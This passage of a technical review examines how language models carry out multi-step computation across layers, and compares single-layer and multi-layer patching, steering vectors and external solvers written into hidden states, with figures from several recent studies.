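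Neither measure follows the computation at the last position very closely. Attention could collect all the numbers there by the middle layers, and later layers could then use them one after another. Erasing the original tokens in those later layers would have no effect. The depth score counts effects on later positions, so it can miss a second step at the position where the model is about to produce its answer. It also averages over whole layers, so a step that depends on a few neurons, as addition does in Llama 3.1 8B, might barely change the score.

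Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, found that harder predictions take more layers, although they mostly compared kinds of words rather than numbers of steps. They used a version of the logit lens with a trained correction for each layer. In Pythia 6.9B and Llama 3 8B, words such as "the" first reached the top rank around layer 5 on average, and nouns, verbs and adjectives closer to layer 20. When the answer to a factual question was several tokens long, its first token reached the top rank around layer 25. Part of this difference arises because early layers tend to predict common words whatever the text, and later layers replace most of those predictions. But the results were similar when Gupta and colleagues recorded the last layer at which a word crossed a given rank instead of the first.

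They also patched between tasks in Pythia 6.9B, copying the state at the answer position from a question about whether a review was positive or negative into a multiple-choice question. When they patched early layers, the model still answered with one of the letters A to D, but when they patched later layers, it answered "positive" or "negative". The model apparently determines the kind of answer before the specific answer. These are stages of a sort, but the experiment doesn't show that one intermediate result is used to compute the next.

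### Why the findings differ

Much of the disagreement comes from how the models were trained. Yao and colleagues' networks were trained on up to 2 million questions that they could answer reliably only by following the chain. A pretrained model has been trained on many texts that mention Lennon and Ono together, so it may reach the answer by association. Csordás and colleagues found the same division. Networks they trained from scratch on mathematics used more layers for later steps, while a pretrained Llama model they fine-tuned mostly did not.

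The results from pretrained models are also more consistent than the studies' conclusions suggest. In Llama 3 8B, Biran and colleagues could read the bridge entity at about layer 9 and the answer at about layer 13 or 14, both in the first half of the model. This is compatible with Csordás and colleagues' finding that the second half mostly refines the output. The months questions are an exception, because Llama 3.1 8B converts the sum into a month after layer 18.

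These fact-based studies of pretrained models are weaker evidence about stages than Feucht and colleagues' swaps, because they either only read the bridge entity or disturbed states that also contained much else. A sharper test, following Yao and colleagues, would replace Lennon with McCartney at each layer in turn, using a donor prompt that doesn't ask about a spouse, and record where the answer changes to McCartney's spouse. If the swap worked in one band of layers but failed in earlier and later ones, that would show that the model uses the bridge entity at that depth.

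Arguing for several write sites in square modulo would require a similar result for the square, because a model may work through one two-step task in stages and answer another by recall.

### Writing the steps out as text

A model can get around the limit on depth by writing down its reasoning. Once it has written "961", the number enters the stack again at layer 1, so every layer can use it, including the layers before the one that computed it. The steps then follow one another across positions in the text, so they no longer all have to fit within a single pass through the layers.

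Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, traced this in nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters. A typical problem is "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Given three worked examples, the model copies the equations it needs and fills in the values, writing B = 5, then A = 1 + 5, then A = 6. Kudo and colleagues trained probes to read the values of A and B at every layer and position.

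Before Qwen2.5 7B began writing its reasoning, the best probe read B correctly in 50.5% of problems and A in only 17.9%. Six of the nine models have almost exactly the same figure for A, so it probably reflects guessing the most common digit. Once the model was writing, probes could read both values in nearly every problem. The same change occurred in all nine models, which suggests that they don't work out the final answer while reading the problem, at least when they will go on to write the steps.

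For the causal test, they divided the hidden states into blocks, each covering one equation and four layers, and replaced one block at a time with states from a problem with different numbers. In Qwen2.5 7B, the equation B = 2 + 3 appears twice, once in the problem and once in the model's own reasoning. Replacing its states in the reasoning changed the value the model wrote for B, but replacing them in the problem had almost no effect. Likewise, the 5 in A = 1 + 5 depended on the step where the model had just written B = 5. In general, replacing a block changed what the model wrote only if the block was in the equation the model was writing or in the latest one that stated the value or equation it needed.

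The task format encourages this reliance on recent text because the model copies each equation before solving it, which leaves little need to refer back to the problem statement. The problem statement did weakly influence B in some other models. Kudo and colleagues also supplied the preceding text and let the model generate only the token under test, so the experiment doesn't show how an altered value would spread through reasoning the model writes freely.

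When a model writes out its steps, the best position for an intervention changes. If the model has written that 31 squared is 961 and is about to take the remainder mod 45, an experimenter who wants it to continue from 784 should intervene at the written 961. The simplest way is to edit the text, which changes the token's starting vector and so affects every layer. Changing the model's representation of the square at the end of the original question would probably do little at any layer, because the model now gets the square from the text it has written.

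## Patching and steering at one layer compared with several

If later stages of the computation disturb a solution written at one layer, or earlier stages miss it, changing several layers should achieve something that changing one cannot. Researchers have compared single-layer and multi-layer interventions mostly with vectors that shift a model's general behaviour and with patches that move facts. Few of the tasks in these comparisons take several steps, and in those that do, the model usually writes the steps out as text.

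### Small changes add up

Suppose an experimenter adds a small vector v to the state after layer l. To a first approximation, the output scores change by J_l v, where J_l is a matrix that gives the change in each score per unit of change in each coordinate of the state. J_l already includes the response of the layers above, as long as that response grows in proportion to v. The effects of small vectors at several layers therefore add up:

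change in output ≈ J_1 v_1 + J_2 v_2 + … + J_L v_L

If one vector at layer 10 raises the score of "16" by 0.2 and another at layer 20 raises it by 0.3, the two together raise it by about 0.5.

Nettasinghe and Joseph (2026), in *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, tested this approximation in GPT-2 models on ten classification tasks, such as telling positive reviews from negative ones. None of the tasks was multi-step. At each layer, they took the average difference between the two classes as a direction, added a small amount of it at the last position, and measured how far the final state moved towards one class, which they call the layer's gain. They then predicted the gains by approximating each layer with a 32-by-32 matrix and multiplying the matrices together. The predictions ranked the layers almost perfectly in GPT-2-large, with an average rank correlation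 of 0.995, but less accurately in the smallest GPT-2, where it was 0.77.

The gains also show how to divide a change among layers. If h_k is the gain of layer k and u_k the amount added there, the total effect is the sum of h_k u_k. The division with the smallest sum of squares is

u_k = target · h_k / (h_1² + … + h_L²)

With three layers whose gains are 1, 2 and 2, and a target of 9, the formula gives changes of 1, 2 and 2, whose squares sum to 1 + 4 + 4 = 9. Equal changes of 1.8 at all three layers give a sum of 9.72, and a single change of 4.5 at one of the layers with gain 2 gives 20.25. In GPT-2-large, this sum was often two to five times as large for equal changes at all layers as for the planned division, and frequently about ten times as large for a change at the last layer alone.

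Squaring penalises large single changes, so spreading a change across layers gives a lower sum of squares even in a purely linear system with no stages. The lower sum therefore does not show that one layer is inadequate. All three interventions move the output by 9, and if we compared them by the plain sum of their amounts, the single change of 4.5 would be the smallest, since the planned division adds up to 5.

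Several writes at the last position can never do more for the next token than one unrestricted write at the highest of the layers used, and this holds exactly for changes of any size. Suppose someone writes at the last position after layers 10 and 20. Earlier positions cannot attend to the last one, so by layer 20 the two writes have changed only the last position's state. A single write after layer 20 could set that state to the same value and produce the same next token. Several writes can still help when each must follow a limited rule, such as applying one fixed matrix, because the layers between them may turn the first write into a change that the rule could not produce by itself.

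### Large changes at several layers

The sum fails when the changes are large, because each layer rescales its input and passes it through nonlinear functions. Wu, Cai and colleagues ran into this problem in *CoT Vectors* (2025) when they tried to capture the effect of chain-of-thought reasoning in a vector. At each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, they recorded the hidden states at the answer to a problem, with and without a written-out solution before it, and took the average difference as that layer's vector. They then added this vector at every forward pass while the model reasoned through 1,000 school-level word problems from GSM8K.

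| Layers changed | Strength | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74.6 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 78.2 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 78.0 |
| 15 | 1.0 | 77.6 |
| 7, 15 | 1.0 | 79.3 |
| 3, 7, 15 | 1.0 | 80.1 |
| 3, 7, 15, 23 | 1.0 | 79.6 |
| 3, 7, 15, 23 | 0.5 | 80.3 |
| 8, 14 | 1.0 | 45.1 |
| All 28 | 0.2 | 76.7 |
| All 28 | 0.3 | 67.1 |
| All 28 | 0.5 | 14.5 |

Steering at all 28 layers helps slightly at a strength of 0.2 but ruins the model's performance at 0.5. Using the layer 14 vector alone lowers performance by about 8 points, while using the layer 8 and layer 14 vectors together lowers it by nearly 30. Unless the layer 8 vector alone does much more damage than the layer 14 vector, the combined damage is greater than the sum of their separate effects.

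Three or four well-chosen layers score about two points higher than the best single layer in the table. We would expect a gain like this if the argument for several sites is right, but it is weak evidence. With 1,000 problems, chance can move each score by about 2.5 points either way, and Wu and colleagues chose these combinations from layers that had already proved helpful. The vectors also encourage a general way of working rather than carrying the solution to a particular problem. GSM8K problems take several steps, but the model writes those steps out over many forward passes.

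### Facts with several routes

Attention from other positions is a further complication, because later positions still read an earlier word's unaltered states in the layers below a change. This does not affect the matrices in Nettasinghe and Joseph's study, because they track only the last position and hold the others fixed.

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, examined how Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B process a name in prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". Each prompt asks for a single fact, so the task is not a multi-step algorithm like square modulo. They first looked for the earliest layer after which the model needs no further processing of the name. They copied the name's state from one layer into all higher layers and checked whether the model still answered "German". In Llama,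 this earliest layer was 4.6 on average.

They then searched for the layers needed to reach that point. In their example, they feed the starting vectors for "Angela Merkel" directly into layer 4 and layer 4's output directly into layer 8. They fill the skipped layers with states from the same prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English. If the model still answers "German", it did not need the skipped layers. A third of the paths they found in Llama, and more than three quarters of those in Qwen, skipped at least one layer between layers that the model needed.

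Most facts also had a second route. When Hochman and colleagues allowed the search to end at a higher layer, they found a different set of layers that worked for 80% of the facts in Llama, ending at layer 13.9 on average. They leave open whether the model uses these routes in normal operation. The second routes affect how to interpret failed interventions, because a layer may contribute to an answer even if disabling it changes nothing.

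An experiment by Hochman and colleagues bears directly on how many layers to write to. They took the name's finished state from the end of the shorter route and wrote it into different sets of layers, while the other layers received the Bill Gates states. The table shows how often the model still gave the right answer.

| Layers that receive the finished state | Llama 3.1 8B (%) | Qwen3 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
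| Only those above the end of the route | 55.5 | 44.0 |
| Those above, plus the layers on the route | 65.6 | 46.8 |
| All layers | 63.0 | 37.4 |

In many cases, supplying the finished state from the end of the route upwards is not enough, because later positions also use the name's earlier states. Adding the layers on the route helps in both models. Writing the same state into every layer helps Llama less and makes Qwen perform worse than writing it only above the route. Dhanraj's design would likewise give decoders at several depths the same solution vector, although each decoder could learn to convert it differently. It would also write at the last position, which no other position reads during that pass, so a one-token answer would avoid the problem with earlier states.

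### Layers that compensate

Hochman and colleagues relate the second routes to earlier reports of self-repair. McGrath and colleagues (2023) found that when they disabled part of a language model, other parts became active and took over its function, which they called the Hydra effect. Wang and colleagues (2022) had described backup attention heads that do the same job as the main heads, but only when something disrupts the main ones.

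Self-repair could weaken a written answer. If the model was about to output a wrong number, later layers might respond to the write by pushing the state back towards that number. The first-order formula covers this response if it is proportional to the change, but not if it begins only once the change is large. A second write at a higher layer might then restore the answer, though a single later write might be enough, as with other disturbances. The reports of self-repair show that later layers can compensate for a removed component, but they don't show that later layers would counteract a finished answer written in by a solver.

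### Two patching studies with negative results

Marín (2026), in *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers*, patched one layer at a time and found almost no effect. The prompts were factual questions in finance, medicine and transport, such as whether a retired client should buy high-yield or treasury bonds. Answering them requires at most applying a rule, not a multi-step calculation. Marín ran each question once with the right one-token answer appended and once with a wrong one, then copied the state entering one layer from the first run into the second. Marín then measured how much each patch closed the gap between the two runs in the right answer's output score.

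In LLaMA-2 13B, the mean effect of patching a single layer was about zero at all depths. In Mistral 7B, it reached 0.32 on one type of question, with a standard deviation of 0.96. Marín concludes that the difference between right and wrong answers does not depend on any single layer in this test, and proposes patching several consecutive layers at once. This could show whether many layers each contribute a little or one local mechanism exists that single-layer patching fails to detect.

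The near-zero scores in this null result suggest that the patch missed the last position or did not work as described. The two runs share every token except the last, so their states are identical at all earlier positions. Copying the last position's state at any one layer should therefore turn the rest of the wrong run into the right run and give a score of exactly 1. At the first layer, the patch amounts to replacing the wrong word with the right one. Marín excluded a third model, StableLM-2 1.6B, because it recovered fully at every layer, including the first, but a correct patch should produce roughly that result (though the model's score of 1.38 on some questions is too high). The near-zero scores are therefore not good evidence that the computation is distributed over many layers. With a correct patch, patching several layers could not do better than patching one.

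*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) provides a more relevant test. It looks for the carry in multi-digit addition, a multi-step algorithm with a known intermediate result. In 47 + 38, the units sum to 15, so the model should write 5 and carry 1 into the tens, which makes 85. An intervention that removed only the carry should change the answer to 75. Dalton tried to change the carry in three ways, always at a single layer, in two versions of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, one from early in its fine-tuning and one from the end.

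In the first test, Dalton trained a probe for the carry, then moved the hidden state at layer 16 or 24 along the probe's direction to the value typical of the opposite carry. This favoured the predicted answer no more than moving the state equally far in random directions did.

For the second test, Dalton trained a method to find the part of the state that, when swapped between two problems, exchanges their carries. The method worked best at layer 7, where it swapped about half of the state's 4,096 dimensions. On new problems, this swap produced the predicted answer 1.6% of the time in the earlier version of the model and 12.5% of the time in the final one.

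The third test was ordinary patching. After screening 31 depths on 16 problems, Dalton replaced the layer 27 states of the eight tokens just before the relevant column. This did not produce the predicted answer in any of 64 new problems.

Dalton says the carry might be distributed over several tokens or layers, or might have a nonlinear form that these methods miss. The results are compatible with needing to intervene at several sites, but no experiment changed several layers at once to see whether that worked better. The direction may instead have represented the carry poorly, since the probes at the end of the prompt identified an incoming carry only 71% to 74% of the time, when always choosing the more common value would score 57%. The model could also have recomputed the carry from the problem's digits, which remained in the text. Finally, the patch at layer 27 came late, so the next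 tokens still read the unaltered states in the lower layers.

### One trained vector against one per layer

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of one layer with all layers in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. They added a vector to the output of one layer and trained only that vector, using reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. They repeated this for every layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and also trained a version with a separate vector at each layer. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, with layers numbered from 0. Sampling picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, while greedy decoding always picks the most probable token.

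| Where the vector acts | Qwen, sampling (%) | Qwen, greedy (%) | Llama, sampling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 14.3 | 24.8 | 11.7 |
| First layer | 35.1 | 37.4 | 21.0 |
| Best single layer | 40.1 (layer 16) | 43.9 (layer 15) | 24.7 (layer 9) |
| Last layer | 29.4 | 38.7 | 14.7 |
| All layers | 42.9 | 42.6 | 25.8 |
| Full fine-tuning, no vector | 43.8 | 46.0 | 26.4 |

With sampling, the best single layer achieves about nine tenths of the improvement that all layers achieve together, in both models. No single layer matches the full set. With greedy decoding, however, several single layers of Qwen do as well as all 28 or slightly better. Sinii and colleagues infer that one vector reaches the right mechanisms but does not concentrate the probabilities enough. On this account, the extra sites mainly make the model more decisive when it samples. For a solver that needs the right answer to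 rank first, this would be a small advantage. (Llama's greedy scores can't settle the matter, because the published all-layer row is identical to the one for sampling, down to the error margins, and is probably a copy of it.)

These problems take several steps, but the model writes them out, as in Wu and colleagues' experiments. The vector is also the same for every problem, so it can only make the model more likely to use abilities it already has, and cannot supply the answer to a particular problem, such as 16.

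The last-layer vector is an example of how accuracy can rise for reasons other than better calculation. In Qwen, its strongest effect was to make the first word of the solution "To". When Sinii and colleagues added "To" to the end of each prompt instead of using the vector, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. In Llama, the favoured word was "Step". In Qwen, accuracy was 36.9% with a vector at the second-to-last layer, 7.5 points higher than with one at the last layer, largely because the final feed-forward block could still process the vector.

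Neighbouring layers can also differ sharply. In Qwen, a vector at layer 22 scored 35.5% and one at layer 25 scored 38.2%, but vectors at layers 23 and 24 scored only about 21%. Sinii and colleagues traced the problem to the rescaling step at the start of layer 25. When they inserted the vector just after that step instead of just before, it worked nearly as well as at layer 25. A decoder placed at such a layer could fail for this reason on any task.

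They then tested whether an early vector turns into the later layers' vectors as it passes through the model. One layer up, it still produced nearly the same change at every token. After that, the changes differed more between tokens and soon had little in common with the vectors trained at those later layers. For example, the effect of the layer 14 vector had a cosine similarity of 0.53 with the layer 15 vector but only 0.13 with the layer 19 vector, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. Yet by the end of the stack, vectors at different layers caused similar average changes, with cosine similarities of at least 0.75 for every pair that did not include the last layer.

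Interventions at different layers thus produce a similar result in different ways. A vector that works at one depth is unlikely to be the right one at another, so a solver that writes at several depths would need a separate decoder for each. By the time an early write reaches a higher layer, its effect also varies from token to token in a way that no fixed vector at that layer could reproduce.

### The best depth depends on the vector

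Wu and colleagues found a different pattern across layers in the same Qwen model. Their extracted vectors tended to help in the early and late layers but had little effect or caused harm in the middle layers. They attribute this to the middle layers' states varying so much between problems that the average difference is not a useful direction for every problem.

To test whether the vector or the layer mattered, they swapped vectors between layers 6 and 14. The layer 6 vector scored 78.2% at its own layer and 75.3% at layer 14. The layer 14 vector scored 66.3% at its own layer and 63.8% at layer 6. They conclude that the vector is at fault, not the location. That is mostly right, since the layer 14 vector does badly at both layers. But the location matters too, because moving the layer 6 vector to layer 14 cuts its gain over the unmodified model from 3.6 points to 0.7.

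Wu and colleagues also trained vectors to make a model without the written solution behave like one that has it. On GSM8K, a trained vector at layer 0 reached 83.5%, better than any combination of extracted vectors they tested. Adding a second at layer 1 lowered the score to 81.0%, and adding a third at layer 2 lowered it to 76.1%. They explain that trained vectors are stronger and push the model too far when they accumulate. They seem to have combined vectors trained separately, whereas Sinii and colleagues trained the vectors for all layers together, so each could adjust to the others. Several decoders for a solver would probably need joint training for the same reason.

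In Qwen, a trained vector worked best at layer 0 in Wu and colleagues' study and at layer 15 or 16 in Sinii and colleagues'. Part of the disagreement may come from the training settings. For Qwen, Wu and colleagues used a learning rate 50 times higher in the first four layers than in the rest, so their curve does not compare depths under equal conditions. The two teams also trained for different goals. These curves do not show which depth is generally best for steering Qwen.

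### Choosing a layer

Choosing a layer by probe error, as Dhanraj and Eliasmith did, takes little compute because it requires no intervention, but the best layer for reading may not be the best one for intervening. Dalton's carry probes did about equally well at all depths, so they gave little indication of where to intervene, and none of the layers tested gave control over the carry. Different ways of reading can also favour different layers. In Marín's six usable models, a probe best separated right from wrong answers between 21% and 52% of the way up the stack. In the runs with a wrong answer, logit-lens scores favoured that answer most strongly at 85% or higher.

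The size of a patching effect is a better guide in principle, since it measures what the model uses. But Hase and colleagues (2023) found that the layers where patching locates a fact are often not the best ones for editing it. Hochman and colleagues suggest an explanation: a fact needs processing at several layers, and an edit can succeed at any necessary stage, even if the knowledge is elsewhere. Their results also show that the layer depends on the details of the patch. When they filled the skipped layers with earlier states of the same name, the second routes in Llama ended at layer 17.7 on average, compared with 13.9 when they used states from another prompt.

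An end-to-end sweep avoids these problems by intervening at each layer in turn and measuring the outcome that matters. It takes more compute, particularly if each layer needs its own training run, but testing only every fourth or fifth layer could miss unexpected failures like those at layers 23 and 24 of Qwen. The best-scoring layer also needs a fresh test. Wu and colleagues report the best layer from their layer-by-layer results, which tends to exaggerate the benefit because the best of 28 noisy scores is partly due to luck. They also found that the best layer for extracted vectors changed completely between datasets.

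Trying every layer may still reveal none that works. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families. Two of the methods compress a few solved examples into a vector and insert it into the model as it processes a prompt without examples. The tasks take only one step, such as giving a word's antonym or a country's capital. The researchers applied the vectors at every layer, one at a time, but the results still varied greatly between models, with little or no benefit in many of them. A poor choice of layer cannot explain these failures, although the tests do not show whether intervening at several layers together would have worked.

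They also tested DoLa, a method that chooses a layer automatically. It compares the model's final prediction with the prediction at the earlier layer that differs from it most, and favours words that became more probable between the two. On a test of truthful answers, DoLa raised the original Llama 7B's score from 26% to 32%. That model belongs to the family for which DoLa's inventors had reported results. Of the nine other models, one improved, five stayed the same and three got worse. A rule for choosing layers that works in one model family therefore needs to be tested again in other families.

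Sweeping over sets of layers is harder still, since there are 4,960 ways to choose three layers from 32. ReFT, a 2024 method that trains small edits to hidden states, treats the set of layers as a hyperparameter. When changes are small, their combined effect is close to the sum of their separate effects, so measuring the gain at each layer separately could narrow the search. The layer 17 decoder replaces half of the hidden state, which is probably not a small change, so single-layer results may not predict how well two such decoders would work together.

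## Feeding outside results into a model at several depths

Most vectors that researchers have tested at one or several layers are the same for every problem, but a solver produces a new result for each one. To pass that result to a model, a designer has to choose where to read the problem, where to write the result, and whether to write the intermediate steps as well as the final answer.

### One answer through several decoders

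In Dhanraj's proposal, the solver runs once, and separately trained decoders at several layers all write the same solution vector into the model. For 31 squared mod 45, the system would read the problem at layer 17 as before and encode the answer, 16, in a symbolic vector s. If the decoders were at layers 17, 22 and 27, each would convert s into a vector suited to its own layer and mix it into the state at the last position.

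The encoder's position limits where the decoders can go, because the layers below it have already run by the time the solver has an answer. With the linear encoder at layer 17, the decoders could go only in the upper half of the stack. The transformer encoder reads the problem at layer 2, so its decoders could go at almost any layer.

The mixing rule would also need to change. If each of the three decoders D_17, D_22 and D_27 averaged its output equally with the current state, the state after the last write would be

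1/8 · h_17 + 1/8 · D_17 s + 1/4 · D_22 s + 1/2 · D_27 s

plus a share of what the layers in between had added. The last decoder would have four times the weight of the first, and only an eighth of the original state would remain. If accuracy improved, the reason might simply be that the system had written the answer more strongly. To keep half of the original state, as the single decoder does, each of the three writes would have to keep about 79% of the current state, since 0.79 cubed is about a half.

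Dhanraj did not build this design with several decoders. Each decoder is a 2,048 by 4,096 matrix, or about 8.4 million weights, so even one at every layer from 2 to 32 would add only about 260 million weights, roughly 3% of the model's size. Training would follow the same two stages as for the single decoder. The second stage requires running the model on every example and calculating gradients from the output back to the lowest decoder, so training three decoders together would take little more computation per example than training the lowest one alone. Most of the computation would go into comparing sets of layers, because each set needs its own training run.

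Dhanraj suggests that attribution graphs, which show how a model's internal features drive one another, could guide the choice of layers. To build one, researchers train networks to describe each layer's activity as a small number of active features, such as one that responds to a particular digit. They then estimate how strongly each feature drives features in later layers and remove the weak links. In the graphs Dhanraj describes for addition, digit features in early layers feed carry features in the middle layers, which feed the digits of the answer. A feature that many paths pass through may be a good place to intervene.

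Building these graphs takes a lot of computing power, and no graph can have a feature for every number because there are infinitely many. The plain 8B model also rarely solves square modulo problems, so most of the graphs for them would describe a computation that ends in a wrong answer. Those graphs might show which layers promote the wrong number, and so where the correct answer needs reinforcing, but they could not show where a correct remainder normally forms.

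### A different result at each depth

Another design would write 961 at an early layer and 16 at a later one. Dhanraj does not propose this, but it fits the argument about stages more closely, because a layer that reduces the square mod 45 would have the square as its input.

The design would need more digit places in the symbolic vector as well as an extra decoder. The vector has three places, too few for the square of any number above 31, which rules out nearly 97% of the numbers from 0 to 999. The largest square, 998,001, needs six. The early write would also help only if some later layer could reduce one number modulo another, and the plain 8B model's modulo score gives little reason to expect this.

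If the model did output 16, the late write alone might have caused it. To test the early write, an experimenter could leave out the late one, change the early one from 961 to 784, and check whether the output changes to 19.

### Calculators with one write site

In *IGC*, Dietz and Klakow (2025) attached a calculator to Llama 3.1 8B just after layer 1. They trained only the added module, which has 17 million weights.

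The module starts at the token where the chat passes from the user to the model, since the question is complete by then. It uses attention to gather the numbers and the operation from all earlier positions, and turns them into definite digits. An exact calculator running on the same chip as the model computes the result. The module stores this result and writes it into the layer 1 state at every later position, and a trained gate sets how strongly each state is changed.

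Writing at every later position lets the module handle answers longer than one token. The product of 324 and 87,332 is 28,295,568, which Llama splits into the tokens 282, 955 and 68. The module supplies the full product again as the model generates each token, so layers 2 to 32 can all use it. Training often failed when Dietz and Klakow aligned numbers by their ones digit. Llama groups digits from the left, so the leading digit always falls in the first token, but which token holds the ones digit depends on the length of the number.

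On BIG-bench Arithmetic, a test of the four basic operations on numbers of up to five digits, the model with the calculator scored 99%. A conventional add-on module of the same size, trained on the same data, scored 70%. The difference was largest on multiplication, where the scores were 99% and 22%.

Dietz and Klakow tried the module at several layers, but only one at a time. Early layers worked best, though the paper gives no figures for the others. The module reads and writes at the same layer, so early layers may have worked best only because the digits are easier to read there. Each problem needs only one operation, so the results do not show whether one layer would be enough for a task in which the model has to continue from a calculated value.

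Dietz and Klakow also tested a module with a second path that bypassed the calculator, so the module could learn arithmetic in the usual way too. Accuracy then varied more during training and ended lower, even though the calculator's results were exact. They suspect that the second path learns faster than the calculator path, interferes with it and generalises poorly.

An earlier system, *OccamLLM* (Dugan, Jimenez Beneto and colleagues, 2024), avoids the question of depth because its outside result bypasses the model's layers. It uses a language model's hidden states to control a symbolic module that does exact arithmetic within a single generation step. A trained switch then chooses between the module's result and the model's own next token. The paper reports 100% accuracy with Llama 3 on single operations, including square roots and logarithms. Later layers can't disturb the result, but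 they also can't use it in a further step during the same pass.

A single write can also insert information other than an answer. Dhanraj tried this on the game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. After each wrong attempt, such as 3 × 6 + 6 − 11, the system encodes the expression as a symbolic vector, labels it with the attempt number, and adds it to a running memory. A decoder at layer 17 writes this memory into the model for the next attempt. After training on about 200 problems, the system earned a higher average reward than the plain model with ten independent attempts. However, the training rewarded correct expressions, so the decoder may have improved the guesses in general without using the stored ones. Dhanraj calls for more extensive tests.

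### Cross-attention between the layers

*Transformers meet Neural Algorithmic Reasoners* (2024) describes TransNAR, a hybrid in which a transformer draws on the output of a separate graph neural network at several depths. The graph network passes information along the connections between items and is trained to carry out classical algorithms. It first runs on a graph version of the problem and produces a vector for each node and each connection.

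Extra attention layers sit between the transformer's own layers. In each, the state at a text position provides a query, and the graph network's vectors provide the keys and values, so the position receives a weighted mix of those vectors. This is called cross-attention, because the queries come from one network and the keys and values from another. A gate controls how much of the mix enters the hidden state. When the transformer is already trained, the gate starts closed so that the new layers do not disrupt what the transformer has learned.

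Under Dhanraj's proposal, several decoders would all write the same 16, whereas cross-attention layers at different depths can take different parts of the graph network's output, because their queries depend on what the transformer has computed so far. On CLRS-Text, a benchmark of classical algorithms written out as text, the hybrid did significantly better than a transformer alone, both on problems like those in training and on others. Because the transformer alone had no connection to the graph network, this comparison cannot show how many connections the hybrid needs.

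TransNAR takes its layout from Flamingo, a 2022 model in which Alayrac and colleagues fed images and video into a fixed language model. In the smallest version of Flamingo, cross-attention at every layer gave a combined score of about 71 on image and video tasks, compared with about 69 for cross-attention at every fourth layer and about 60 for a single connection in the middle. Several connections were clearly better than one, although the version with one also had far fewer trained weights. These tasks are also very different from giving the model a number, since a picture contains many details and the model may need different ones at different depths.

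### One state written into every layer

Mohri (2026), in *Rational Transductors*, describes a system whose layout closely matches Dhanraj's proposal. One vector goes into every layer of a transformer, through a separate trained matrix for each. It comes from an automaton, a device that holds a state and updates it by a fixed rule with each token it reads. The rule is a matrix M for each possible token x, and the state h after token t is

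h_t = M_(x_t) · h_(t−1)

Suppose the task is to count the 1s in a string of 0s and 1s, modulo 5. The state can be a list of five numbers, all 0 except for a single 1 that marks the current count. The matrix for the token "1" moves the mark one place along, or from the last place back to the first. The matrix for "0" leaves the mark where it is. After 1, 0, 1, 1, the mark is in the place for a count of 3. Mohri's system learns the automaton's matrices during training, whereas the Python solver is written by hand.

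The updates depend only on the input tokens, so the system can compute every state before the transformer runs. It then changes the state z that enters layer l at position t to

z_t + W_l · h_t

where W_l is that layer's own matrix. A solver that reads from layer 17 cannot do this, because it has no result to give to the layers below.

Mohri argues that a result added only at the input would have to persist in the hidden state alongside everything else the model stores there, and that repeated rescaling would weaken it. Adding the result again at each layer avoids this. The argument is plausible, but the weakening is evidently not always serious. Dietz and Klakow's calculator and Dhanraj's layer 2 solver each write an exact result once, in an early layer of a 32-layer model, and most answers still reach the output.

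In one experiment, Mohri trained small two-layer networks to count modulo 5 on strings of 40 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 1,000. The network with the automaton stayed above 99% accuracy, while a standard transformer fell to about 20%, no better than guessing. The standard transformer was bound to do poorly on longer strings because it had learned vectors for only the first 40 positions and used random ones for the rest.

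The model has only two layers, so writing at every layer means writing at two sites, and the comparison with a standard transformer does not show that both are needed. For a closely related task, Mohri's own proof suggests that one site is enough. To prove that the design can tell whether a string has an odd number of 1s, Mohri writes the automaton's state into the final layer only, and a simple linear readout gives the answer. As with the Python solver, the transformer only has to report a finished result.

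### Returning late results to an early layer

*Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) uses no outside solver, but takes results from many sites in the model's own upper layers and writes them back at a single site in a lower layer.

They began with two-hop questions such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", whose answer is Leopold. On 568 questions that involve only people, Llama 2 7B answered 52.3% correctly and gave the bridge entity, here Mozart's mother Maria, for 42.4%. In the failures, the last position drew heavily on the position of "mother" at around layer 28. That left only a few layers to look up Maria's spouse, and the late information raised the score of "Maria" more than that of "Leopold". An intermediate result that arrives too late can therefore favour the wrong answer. In a design that writes both 961 and 16, the model might output 961 if the square were written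 in a late layer.

Back attention sends such information down to a layer that still has most of the stack above it. The model first runs as usual. A lower layer's states h_s then provide queries, and the states h_t from higher layers provide keys and values:

B = softmax((h_s W_Q)(h_t W_K)ᵀ / √d′) (h_t W_V) W_O

The four W matrices are trained, and d′ is the length of the query and key vectors. The system adds B to the lower layer's input and runs the model again from there. This resembles the back-patching that Biran and colleagues did by hand, except that training determines which positions and layers to copy from. For the Mozart question, the trained weights mainly brought the states at "mother" from layers 27 to 30 into layer 6 at the last position.

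Yu and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch to add two or three numbers below 100. A one-layer network reached 83.8% accuracy, a two-layer network 92.5%, and a one-layer network with back attention 93.8%. The network with back attention had just over half as many weights as the two-layer one, but it did not save steps of computation. Its single layer runs twice, and the second run can work on the results of the first.

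They also compared write sites one at a time in a pretrained model. The original Llama 7B got 67.1% of sums of three numbers right, and training back attention at layer 6 raised this to 93.2%. Accuracy fluctuated widely across layers 0 to 5 and declined steadily above layer 6. These results do not isolate the effect of write depth, because back attention reads from the layer it writes to and all those above it, so moving the write site up also leaves fewer layers to read from.

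With back attention at layer 6, Llama 3.1 8B improved on all five of the reasoning datasets that they tested.

| Dataset | Original model (%) | With back attention (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One-digit arithmetic with several operations | 74.6 | 98.5 |
| SVAMP (word problems) | 56.0 | 70.7 |
| MultiArith (word problems with several steps) | 30.0 | 86.2 |
| TwoHop (factual questions) | 8.8 | 42.7 |
| StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions) | 65.4 | 87.0 |

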